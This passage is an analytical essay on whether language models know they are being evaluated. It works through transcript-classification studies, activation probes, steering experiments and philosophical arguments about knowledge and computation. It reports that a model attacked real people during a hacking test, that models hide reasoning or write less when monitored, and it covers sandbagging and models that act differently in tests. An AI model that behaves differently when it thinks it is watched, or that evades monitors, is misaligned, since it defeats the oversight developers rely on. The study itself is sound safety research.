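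People usually state only the fact and the verdict, for example, that a language model knows it is in a test. Developers and governments judge models partly by how they behave in tests, so a model that recognises tests could behave well there and differently elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

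### Which fact the experiments are about

Most experiments on whether a model knows it is being tested compare texts from tests with texts from real use. A researcher feeds both kinds to the model, so "someone is testing this model now" is true in every run, and the model knows it trivially. The runs differ in where the text came from, so these experiments can show at most that a model knows a text's origin. To apply the result to a model in use, we have to assume that real requests look like the collected ones.

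"This is a test" is also a different fact from "nothing here is real". In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Whatever variables we choose, the model in the original incident did not know that its targets were simulated, because they were real and an agent can know only truths.

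### Asking models to classify transcripts

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic study of this kind, by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. The study measured performance by AUROC, the share of pairs of test and deployment transcripts in which the test transcript gets the higher score, with ties counting half. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

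Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript and used the share of "test" answers as the score. Needham and colleagues had used the same five questions for every model, whereas Li and colleagues used a fifth of the data to choose the best set for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

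The question comes after the transcript, so the model's context differs from its context during the task. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. The bound also covers only what a model can recognise. Its state may contain more, since activations may separate two transcripts that get the same answers.

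The mix of transcripts in the collection also affects the scores. Li and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts produced by the same six models. The model that produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. If a collection's tests come from one company's models and its deployment transcripts from another's, a judge can partly separate them by writing style. Li and colleagues also replaced up to nine messages at the end of each transcript with the judge's own, but the effect stayed about as large, so they recommend taking deployment transcripts from the judge's own family of models.

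### Why a good score is not strict knowledge

If the AUROC is below 1, no cut-off on the score separates every test from every deployment transcript. Suppose two states count as the same when their scores fall on the same side of a cut-off. Then, for any cut-off, there is at least one test that the model does not know is a test, because either a deployment transcript falls on the upper side with the tests or a test falls on the lower side with the deployment transcripts.

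The model may still know that some transcripts are tests. If only tests score above 0.9, it knows that a transcript scoring 0.95 is a test. AUROC does not show whether any range of scores contains only tests.

AUROC can also be low when the state determines the fact completely. In the small network, let h be the score for "the sender is 1". This score is 0.01 or 2.01 when the sender is 1, and 0 or 2 when the sender is 0. The input with sender 1 scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Yet each value of h belongs to only one input, so with exact matching the network always knows the sender. Knowledge requires only that the two groups of inputs never share a state, whereas a good AUROC requires higher scores for one group than for the other.

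### Reading the distinction from activations

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by looking for the distinction between testing and deployment in the activations of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each combination of 80 layers and six sets of training texts, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations for testing and for deployment, which gave 480 probes. They scored a prompt by measuring how far each token's activations point in a probe's direction and averaging over the tokens.

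The chosen probe, from layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a labelled set of texts from the two settings. Random directions in the same layer reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters in the prompt 0.598. Choosing the layer by its score on these same texts inflates the probe's result somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap between it and these baselines.

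The probe mistakenly scored real users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, often multiple-choice, and few users write that way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its origin by having another language model rewrite users' messages as benchmark questions, and by using opening lines from a dialogue test as tests in conversational form.

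These four groups correspond to the inputs of the small network if t = 1 means benchmark format and s = 1 means that the text comes from a test. The table shows how often two probes on a Llama model with 8 billion weights classified each group as a test. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and users' messages, as in earlier work. The paired probe learned from all four groups.

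| Group | (t,s) | Small network's output | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | (1,1) | 1 | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' messages | (0,0) | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | (1,0) | 1 | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test prompts | (0,1) | 0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe behaves almost exactly like the small network's output, which depends only on t. If the run space contains only the first two groups, no user's message falls on the probe's "test" side, so the model knows the origin of 98.8% of the tests. Once we add the rewritten messages to the run space, the model knows the origin of none of the tests.

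Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe, which suggests that it responds to the template. The paired probe may have succeeded by learning to recognise particular sources instead of anything that tests have in common. The tests come from four datasets, and the users' messages, rewritten or not, all come from one collection.

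*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for format differently, using 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. A probe trained on these pairs cannot rely on templates, but it may respond to explicit mentions of a benchmark, which a well-disguised test would not contain.

A probability threshold allows for more errors by the paired probe, but the result depends on how common tests are. Among prompts in benchmark format, the probe flags 98.5% of tests and 7.2% of users' messages. If half of such prompts are tests, a flagged prompt is a test with probability 0.985/(0.985 + 0.072) ≈ 0.93. The probability rises above 0.99 if nine in ten are tests and falls to about 0.12 if one in a hundred is. With a threshold of 0.95, the same model with the same activations would therefore know that it has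 a test question on a server used mainly for testing, but not in ordinary use.

### What models write about being in a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention tests in it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 on models it had tested before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of the episodes of one of these pre-release tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

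This figure has no comparison group, which limits its value as evidence of knowledge. Every episode was a test, so relative to these runs the model knows that it is in a test in all of them, including the other 4%. To learn anything about the model, we would need to know how often it considers the same possibility in ordinary use. If it does so in 96% of real conversations too, its remarks carry no information about whether it is in a test. Considering a possibility is also different from concluding that it is true.

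A model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it. The same news report says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

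*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%. An investigator with tools for reading activations examined transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more required the activations to connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because they use different variables, runs and criteria. Anthropic's criterion is closer to Moses's rule of thumb because it counts only recognition that the model acts on. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the recognition changes behaviour.

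### How the verdict changes

The table applies the runs definition to each kind of evidence. The fact to be known is that the text comes from a test, and the point is a moment after the model has read the text.

| Evidence | Variables | Run space | States are the same if | Does the model know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues | answers about a transcript | 1,000 test and deployment transcripts | scores are on the same side of a cut-off | not for every test |
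| Nguyen and colleagues | one direction in layer 23 | labelled texts from testing and deployment | scores are on the same side of a cut-off | not for every test |
| Devbunova, standard probe | one direction in layer 24 | benchmark questions and users' messages | scores are on the same side of a cut-off | for 98.8% of tests |
| Devbunova, standard probe | one direction in layer 24 | the same, plus rewritten messages | scores are on the same side of a cut-off | for no test |
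| Devbunova, paired probe | one direction in layer 24 | conversational prompts only | scores are on the same side of a cut-off | for every test |
| Devbunova, paired probe | one direction in layer 24 | all four groups | scores are on the same side of a cut-off | for no test |
| AISI | written reasoning | episodes of one test | both or neither consider a test | always, trivially |
| Injectivity theorem | last-token activations | each text has only one origin | exactly equal | always |
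| Injectivity theorem | last-token activations | users may also paste in test questions | exactly equal | not for those questions |

The paired probe has a lower error rate than the standard one but still gives no strict knowledge over all four groups, because 7.2% of the rewritten messages are enough to rule out strict knowledge on the "test" side. The last row shows that finer variables would not help when a tester and a user might send the same question, because the activations are the same in both runs.

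### Five checks

A claim can be true under its stated choices and still say little about the network. These checks look for that.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The untrained network gets the same verdict |
| Look for runs in which the fact is false | There are none, so any object would know it |
| Change the cell width, cut-off or tolerance slightly | The verdict changes |
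| Add plausible runs | The verdict changes |
| Change the state and watch the action | The action stays the same, or an unrelated change has the same effect |

Exact matching always gives an untrained transformer the same verdict about its own text as a trained one. Comparing trained and untrained networks with a probe requires training a new probe on the untrained network's activations. Nguyen and colleagues' random directions are a different control because they keep the trained network. Benchmark questions have visible marks such as lettered options, so a probe on an untrained network might separate them from chat quite well. In that case, the trained model's activations would still carry the distinction, but that would not show that training produced it.

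The 96% figure fails the check for runs in which the fact is false. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' results also fail it if we read them as evidence of knowledge. Their probe classified 100% of the prompts in a test about insider trading as test-like, 94.2% in a test of deliberate underperformance and 37% in one about lying. These percentages are useful measures of how artificial the tests look, but every prompt comes from a test, so they include no runs in which the fact is false.

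For the third check, it helps to report the whole range over which a verdict holds, such as all tolerances below 0.01 for the small network's knowledge of its sender. Nguyen and colleagues chose their probe's cut-off to give the best balance of errors on one set of texts, then used it on all the others. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses cut-offs chosen on the same set. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, but the two cells do, so a strict verdict would also need the results for neighbouring cut-offs.

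Rewording a question can matter as much as moving a cut-off. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, at most 5% of its answers pointed to a test, but more than 89% did when they asked about the same transcripts' origin.

Devbunova's rewritten messages are plausible runs to add, since real users sometimes send multiple-choice questions. Tests can also become more like real use. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test environments so realistic that none of the tested models could reliably tell the resulting transcripts from deployment data. Anyone who claims that current models know when they are in a test has to say whether the run space includes tests like these.

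A probe may also fail on other texts that have not been rewritten. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes to predict whether a model would emit a certain marker. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. The best of the ten had a median of 0.661.

The last check is whether the variable belongs in the local state by Moses's rule of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a suffix to the prompt that suggested deployment recovered 83%, so the behaviour could change, but pushing along this direction barely changed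 it.

Autoencoder latents recovered more, up to 25%, but a latent for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. A change in behaviour after such a push is therefore weak evidence that the model was using its recognition of a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found that changing activations in a single layer barely affected three models, although probes could read the distinction well. It concludes that a stronger change across several layers is necessary, so a weak effect from one layer does not prove that the model ignores the information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a positive case in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. But that model had learned to use the distinction, and the same paper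 cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

Stated beliefs and actions can also differ in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

### What a formal proof could cover

Once all six parts are explicit and the run space is finite, a knowledge claim is a mathematical statement that a computer can check. For the small network, the claim that it always knows the sender after the computation means that any two of the four inputs with the same value of 2t + 0.01s also have the same s. Comparing every pair of inputs is enough to check this. For Li and colleagues' collection, the check would require comparing each of the 413 tests with each of the 333 deployment transcripts, 137,529 pairs in all. If no pair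 shares a cell, the model knows the origin of every transcript in the collection.

Checking a knowledge claim for every text that a model can accept is much harder. The set is finite, because the context has a limit, but it is far too large to check one by one. A proof would have to use the weights to establish the claim for whole groups of texts at once.

The proof must also describe the arithmetic the computer does. Nguyen and colleagues and Devbunova ran their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Suppose the small network's topic coefficient were 4 instead of 2. In exact arithmetic, h would be 4 or 4.01 when the topic is 1, and the network would always know the sender. In bfloat16 the next number after 4 is 4.03125, so the computer stores 4.01 as 4, and the network does not know the sender whenever the topic is 1. A proof about exact numbers would be correct but would give the wrong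 answer for the network on the computer. On a server with varying batch sizes, the model in the proof would have to include every order in which the additions may happen.

The person who writes the statement chooses the facts, variables, runs and cells, and a proof checker cannot tell whether those choices fit the world. If the run space contains no users who send test questions, the checker will accept a proof that a model always knows when a question comes from a test. If a student later pastes an exam question into the chat, the proof is still valid, but the model has no way to know that the student is not a tester.

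## Whether any choice is more than a convention

What a network counts as knowing depends on the variables in its local state, the possible runs and the rule for when two states are the same. These choices look like conventions, because a proof checker accepts whichever ones someone writes into a claim. A short argument leads to the same conclusion. Nothing physical about the network selects one combination of choices, so no verdict about what it knows is a fact about the network alone.

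The small network example already shows that verdicts about knowledge depend on the choice of local state and possible runs, since the verdict on its sender changes with those choices. It is harder to show that nothing physical selects the choices, because that requires ruling out every selection rule anyone might propose.

Halpern and Moses accept that there is "no unique 'correct' answer" to what it means for a processor to know a fact, because different interpretations suit different applications. They use the complete history for an impossibility proof, but to find an efficient protocol they would look for a view that contains very little information and is still enough for the task. If an interpretation allows falsehoods, however, they call it belief rather than knowledge, so a probability threshold of 0.95 would give the small network beliefs about its sender.

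### Rocks and automata

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, so a rock would run any such program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it.

Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. We can therefore group the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and the rest as B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, like the automaton. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

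Chalmers objects that an implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. If the surroundings had been slightly different, the rock would have entered states that Putnam's grouping does not cover. The automaton may also have states that it doesn't reach in these seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states that an automaton goes through as it runs a program.

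Applied to knowledge, Chalmers's objection amounts to requiring more runs. Suppose the run space contains only the seven minutes that took place. The rock is in each exact state only once, so at 12:03 it knows everything that is true at 12:03, including the topic of a message that a computer is reading in the next room. If we add a run in which the rock is in the same state but the topic is different, the rock no longer knows the topic. Grouping its states cannot restore this knowledge, because grouping never adds knowledge of a ground fact.

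Chalmers then shows that his own objection is not enough to rescue computation. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's successive states to the states the automaton goes through from one starting point. If this misses some of the automaton's states, we match those to the clock's states with the dial at 2, and so on. Every transition of the automaton then has a physical counterpart that would occur if the object were in the right state. Many objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial, so they implement every automaton that takes no input.

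A clock with a dial does not know the topic of a message, because its readings are the same whatever the topic is. Claims about knowledge are therefore harder to make trivial than claims about computation, as long as the fact varies between runs and the object's state does not vary with it.

The choice of grouping still matters when the state varies. A device that adds two bits has state 0, 1 or 2. If we group 1 with 2, it computes whether at least one bit is 1, and if we group 0 with 1, it computes whether both are. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) cites a small network that likewise computes either function. The paper points out that if we may assign any meaning to any state, a network that always settles into one state encodes every possible set of logical sentences. It concludes that the assignment needs restrictions, but reports that nobody has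 found a general rule for which assignments are relevant to the data a network learns from.

### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Chalmers eventually answered with automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, with causal relations among the parts that match those in the automaton. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), recent work on neural networks has produced a stronger triviality argument that also affects this answer.

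The work concerns a test of whether a network runs a certain algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the value it would have on another input, and let the computation continue. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. If the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for all such replacements, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network. Before making replacements, researchers may re-describe the network's state in other coordinates without losing information.

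A strange algorithm passes this test for the small network. It first checks whether the topic and the sender differ. If they are the same, it outputs the sender, and if they differ, it outputs the opposite of the sender. The result always equals the topic, which is the right output. The table redescribes each value of h in the algorithm's terms.

| Input (t,s) | h | Do the bits differ? | Sender |
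|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | no | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | yes | 1 |
| (1,0) | 2 | yes | 0 |
| (1,1) | 2.01 | no | 1 |

Suppose we run the network on (0,0) and replace "no" in the third column with the "yes" from (1,0). The state is now "yes" with sender 0, which corresponds to h = 2, so the network outputs 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, since the bits differ and the sender is 0. Their outputs also match for every other replacement. By this test, the network uses the sender on every message, although the sender never affects its output.

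*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mapping like this exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must be injective, and each layer must have states that lead to every possible output. The network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order. The network must also solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to an algorithm whose answers differ from the network's.

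Injectivity has the same effect here as in exact matching. If a state identifies the whole input, it determines every intermediate result that any algorithm could compute from the input, and an unrestricted mapping can extract whichever one we want.

Sutter and colleagues found such mappings by training them. One task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". With a flexible non-linear mapping, language models with random weights passed the replacement test every time, though they could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem. But the mappings are not always easy to find. In another task, the networks compared four vectors, and the proposed algorithm began by copying the first. No trained mapping got more than about half of the replacements right there.

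### What linear mappings restore

Sutter and colleagues found that the test became informative again when they allowed only linear mappings. For a model with 410 million weights, a large non-linear mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Linear mappings improved roughly in step with the model and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained.

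The restriction also excludes the strange algorithm. Suppose the small network stores 2t and 0.01s as two numbers and adds them in the next layer. A linear mapping would need a coordinate that represents whether the bits differ. If we run the network on (0,0) and replace this coordinate with its value from each of the four inputs in turn, the output depends on which side of a threshold the new value lies. The values from (0,1) and (1,0) would therefore have to lie on one side and those from (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. This is impossible because the two pairs of values have the same sum when the coordinate is linear.

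Suppose a network counts as knowing a fact only if a hyperplane separates the states where the fact is true from those where it is false. The small network then knows the topic and the sender but not whether they differ, even though that follows from knowing both. This restriction therefore breaks the S5 law that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.

A linear mapping can also miss information that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its length gives the position. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained language model that uses a variable stored in a non-linear form. But this does not prove that linear mappings are the right ones, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings.

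*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings do not always reveal what a network does either. The small network with two stored numbers, T = 2t and S = 0.01s, illustrates the problem. We can describe its state by the coordinates S and T − 200S, a linear mapping that loses no information. On the input (0,0) both coordinates are 0. If we replace S with 0.01, its value on (0,1), and keep the other coordinate at 0, converting back gives T = 2, so h is 2.01 and the output changes to 1. This makes the sender seem to control the output, although the network outputs 0 on the actual input (0,1). The mapping ties S, which carries the sender, to T, which changes the output, so replacing S also changes T.

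In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a link in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so the algorithm taught in school carries a one. When they replaced the model's supposed representation of the carry with its counterpart from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, the answer changed from 91 to 81, as that algorithm predicts. But when they removed the two directions that the mapping used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore seems not to need these directions for addition, though other parts may have compensated for their removal.

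*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under replacements also does not locate a variable. To locate one, researchers have to assign separate parts of the network to separate variables. All these results support the claim that the replacement test alone does not select the mapping, but some mappings still give better predictions than others.

### Definitions from physics

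*The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) is a series of essays that looks for physical conditions under which knowledge accumulates in part of a system. It rejects four candidates: resemblance between a map and its territory, mutual information, mutual information between levels of a digital system, and whatever brings about effective action.

If we define knowledge as mutual information, even the metal case of a computer has knowledge, because stray marks in the metal carry information. A more restricted definition looked attractive because it avoids this. In a digital system, it treats memory as bits and ignores exact voltages, which excludes the marks. But Flint found that this definition did not distinguish raw recordings from useful models built from them. A camera that has recorded a whole country carries more information about it than a road map does, yet the map may be the better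 candidate for knowledge.

The definition by action comes closest to Moses's rule of thumb. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tests it by imagining moving an agent into a different environment at the last moment. A go-kart that has planned a right turn does worse if we swap in a left turn than if it had approached the left turn from the start. The difference measures how much it had learned about the turn. A go-kart that drives until it hits a wall does equally well either way, so by this measure it had learned nothing, even if an onboard hard drive was recording everything.

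We can apply this test to the small network after it has computed h from the message (1,0). If we then swap the message for (0,0) or (1,1), the network still outputs 1, which is wrong for (0,0) and right for (1,1). By this test, the network has learned the topic but not the sender. The test requires no tolerance or cell width, but we still have to say which outputs count as right.

Flint rejects this definition because of a ship that maps a coast accurately and then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, but Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner suggests we count the map as knowledge because we expect somebody could read it. If so, what counts as knowledge depends on possible readers as well as on the ship.

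Four failures do not rule out a successful physical definition. They also depend on the example chosen as the standard, since someone willing to say that the ship knew nothing has no reason to reject the definition by action. The rule of thumb has a related limit, because the Knowledge of Preconditions principle holds for any state that determines the action.

### What training selected a state to do

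The teleological accounts of the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske use a system's history to determine what its states represent. For Dretske, a state represents a condition if learning gave the state control over some behaviour because the state indicated that condition. Millikan looks at whatever uses the state and asks which condition explains why such uses succeeded in the past. Training adjusts a network's weights according to how good its outputs are, so it is a natural counterpart of learning.

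Suppose the topic's coefficient in the small network grew to 2 during training because this made the outputs correct, while the sender's coefficient of 0.01 is left over from the random initial weights. On these accounts, h represents the topic and not the sender, although it carries information about both, and an untrained network represents nothing about its input, because training has not yet selected anything. The accounts therefore avoid two of the oddest results of exact matching.

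However, the training data do not always settle the answer. If training used only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), the topic and the sender always agreed, and training strengthened both coefficients for the same reason. Nothing in that history makes h a sign of one bit rather than the other. Philosophers have the same difficulty with a frog that snaps at flies, because its ancestors' success is equally compatible with a state that represents flies, frog food or small dark moving things.

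According to the accounts, what a network's states represent also depends on its history. If someone picked the coefficients 2 and 0.01 at random, the network would behave exactly like the trained one, but on these accounts its states would represent nothing. Whether this is a defect depends on what we want to explain. We need the history to explain why training produced these weights, but not to work out what an attacker could learn from h.

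Representation also differs from knowledge in the runs account because a representation can be false, while an agent can know only truths. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for representation. A state must carry information about a property, the system must use this information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. We can express this with runs by treating those that resemble training as normal and asking what a state carries in them. The state misrepresents the property when it occurs in some other run where the fact is false. Suppose that a network's output represents the sender, and that the two always agreed in training. On the input (1,0), the output then misrepresents the sender as 1. The runs account has to include this run when it is the actual one, which leads to the simpler conclusion that the network does not know the sender.

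### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the Natural World*, look for levels of description that are self-contained. A level is self-contained if knowing the finer details beneath it would not improve predictions of its future. For instance, someone who knows a program's state usually can't predict what it will do next any better by measuring the voltages in the chip. Whether a level is self-contained is a fact about the system's dynamics.

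But a system can have many self-contained levels. One example is the network that halves its running number x at each message and adds the new topic. If successive topics are independent, the latest topic is a self-contained level, and so are the last two topics together, the last three, and x itself. Another is whether the number of messages with topic 1 so far is even or odd, because each new topic either changes this or leaves it alone. In exact arithmetic, x determines whether that number is even or odd, because the binary digits of x are the topics.

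Under the first of these levels, the network knows the latest topic. Under the even-or-odd level, it knows whether the count is even but not what the latest topic was, and neither level is finer than the other. Self-containment rules out some descriptions, such as the single cut at x = 0.5, because knowing x improves the prediction. It still allows more than one level, so Rosas and colleagues describe a hierarchy of levels without singling one out. Causal states give a unique coarsest grouping, but only once someone has chosen what to predict.

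### Variables that different learners must share

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when two learners must have a variable in common. The learners observe the same data and assign it the same probabilities, but may explain it with different hidden variables.

Suppose each conversation consists of two messages on one topic, either message is enough to identify the topic, and the senders of the two messages are independent. Then once we know the topic, the first message gives no further information about the second.

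Suppose another learner has a hidden variable M that also accounts for the whole connection between the messages, so that they are independent given M. The topic is a function of the first message and also a function of the second, so for any fixed value of M it is independent of itself, which means it is constant. Any hidden variable that explains the connection must therefore determine the topic, whatever else it contains.

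This result is the best reason so far to treat one variable as more than a convention, because two researchers working independently would both have to include that variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. But it does not apply to the sender of the first message, because the second message does not reveal that sender. Someone also has to choose the observations and divide them into parts. If the parts are the topic and the sender of a single message, and these two bits are independent, the parts share no information.

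The theorem is also about what a learner's model of the world must contain. It does not identify which activations carry the topic or when the network uses them, so it leaves the choice of local state open.

### Choices that depend on a purpose

The argument for convention has a true premise, since none of these proposals selects one local state, one run space and one sameness rule for every case. Its conclusion that no verdict is a fact about the network alone is also true, but this doesn't make the verdicts conventions. Knowledge relates a system's state to the world, so on any account it could not be a fact about the system alone. Relations need not be conventions. For example, it is not a convention that Alice is taller than Bob, though this is not a fact about Alice alone.

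A choice made for a purpose is not arbitrary. Someone who relies on the small network's output wants to know what that output guarantees, so the output is the right local state for them, and by that standard the network knows only the topic. A privacy officer wants to know what a thief could learn from a stolen copy of h. The thief can read every digit, so for the officer two states match only if they are exactly equal, and by that standard h carries the sender as well. The two disagree about whether the network knows the sender only until each says what the claim is for. Similarly, the opponent in a bet determines which of Halpern and Tuttle's probability spaces to use.

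Geiger and colleagues take a similar view of mappings. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping matches to it, but not that every such match explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child can judge whether two pairs of faces show the same relation, and we explain this by an algorithm for comparing relations, the child should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows.

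Unlike a convention, a mapping can fail such a test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it did badly, because it had matched the algorithm only to the sentences it had seen. Someone could still pick a purpose to suit the verdict they want, which is the generality problem again, so it helps to state the purpose before looking at the verdict.

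Some conclusions about what a network knows don't depend on which local state we choose. Suppose we admit every state that determines the network's action, as the rule of thumb suggests, and count two states as the same only if they match exactly. Each of these states distinguishes runs at least as finely as the action does. So if the network knows a ground fact when its local state is its action, it knows that fact under every admissible state.

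The small network therefore knows the topic whichever admissible state we choose, but whether it knows the sender depends on whether we choose h or the output.

For a language model, this method gives few verdicts if the action is a single token, because a model can output "Paris" in many different situations. It gives more if the action is a whole reply. Suppose a model writes a correct summary of a document, and would write that summary only for documents that mention a fire. Then it knows that the document mentions a fire under every choice of local state that determines the reply. This verdict still depends on the run space, because one run in which the same summary follows a document that doesn't mention a fire is enough to remove it.

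The table sorts the parts of a claim into those that no purpose can change, those that a purpose narrows down, and those that a purpose usually leaves free.

| | Variables | Runs | When states are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Nothing outside the agent's own history | The actual run is included | Every state is the same as itself |
| Narrowed by the purpose | Whatever the action in question depends on | Situations the user expects to meet, including some where the fact is false | Differences too small for the reader to measure, or for the action to depend on |
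| Usually free | Which of several sufficient states to use | Remote cases such as memory faults | Where bins begin, how many clusters there are, whether a threshold is 0.95 or 0.96 |

The possible runs must include the actual run, because otherwise an agent could "know" something false. The free choices can still change whether the network counts as knowing something, as moving the bins for h by 0.005 did. Neither the person who relies on the output nor the privacy officer has any reason to prefer one position of the bins to the other.
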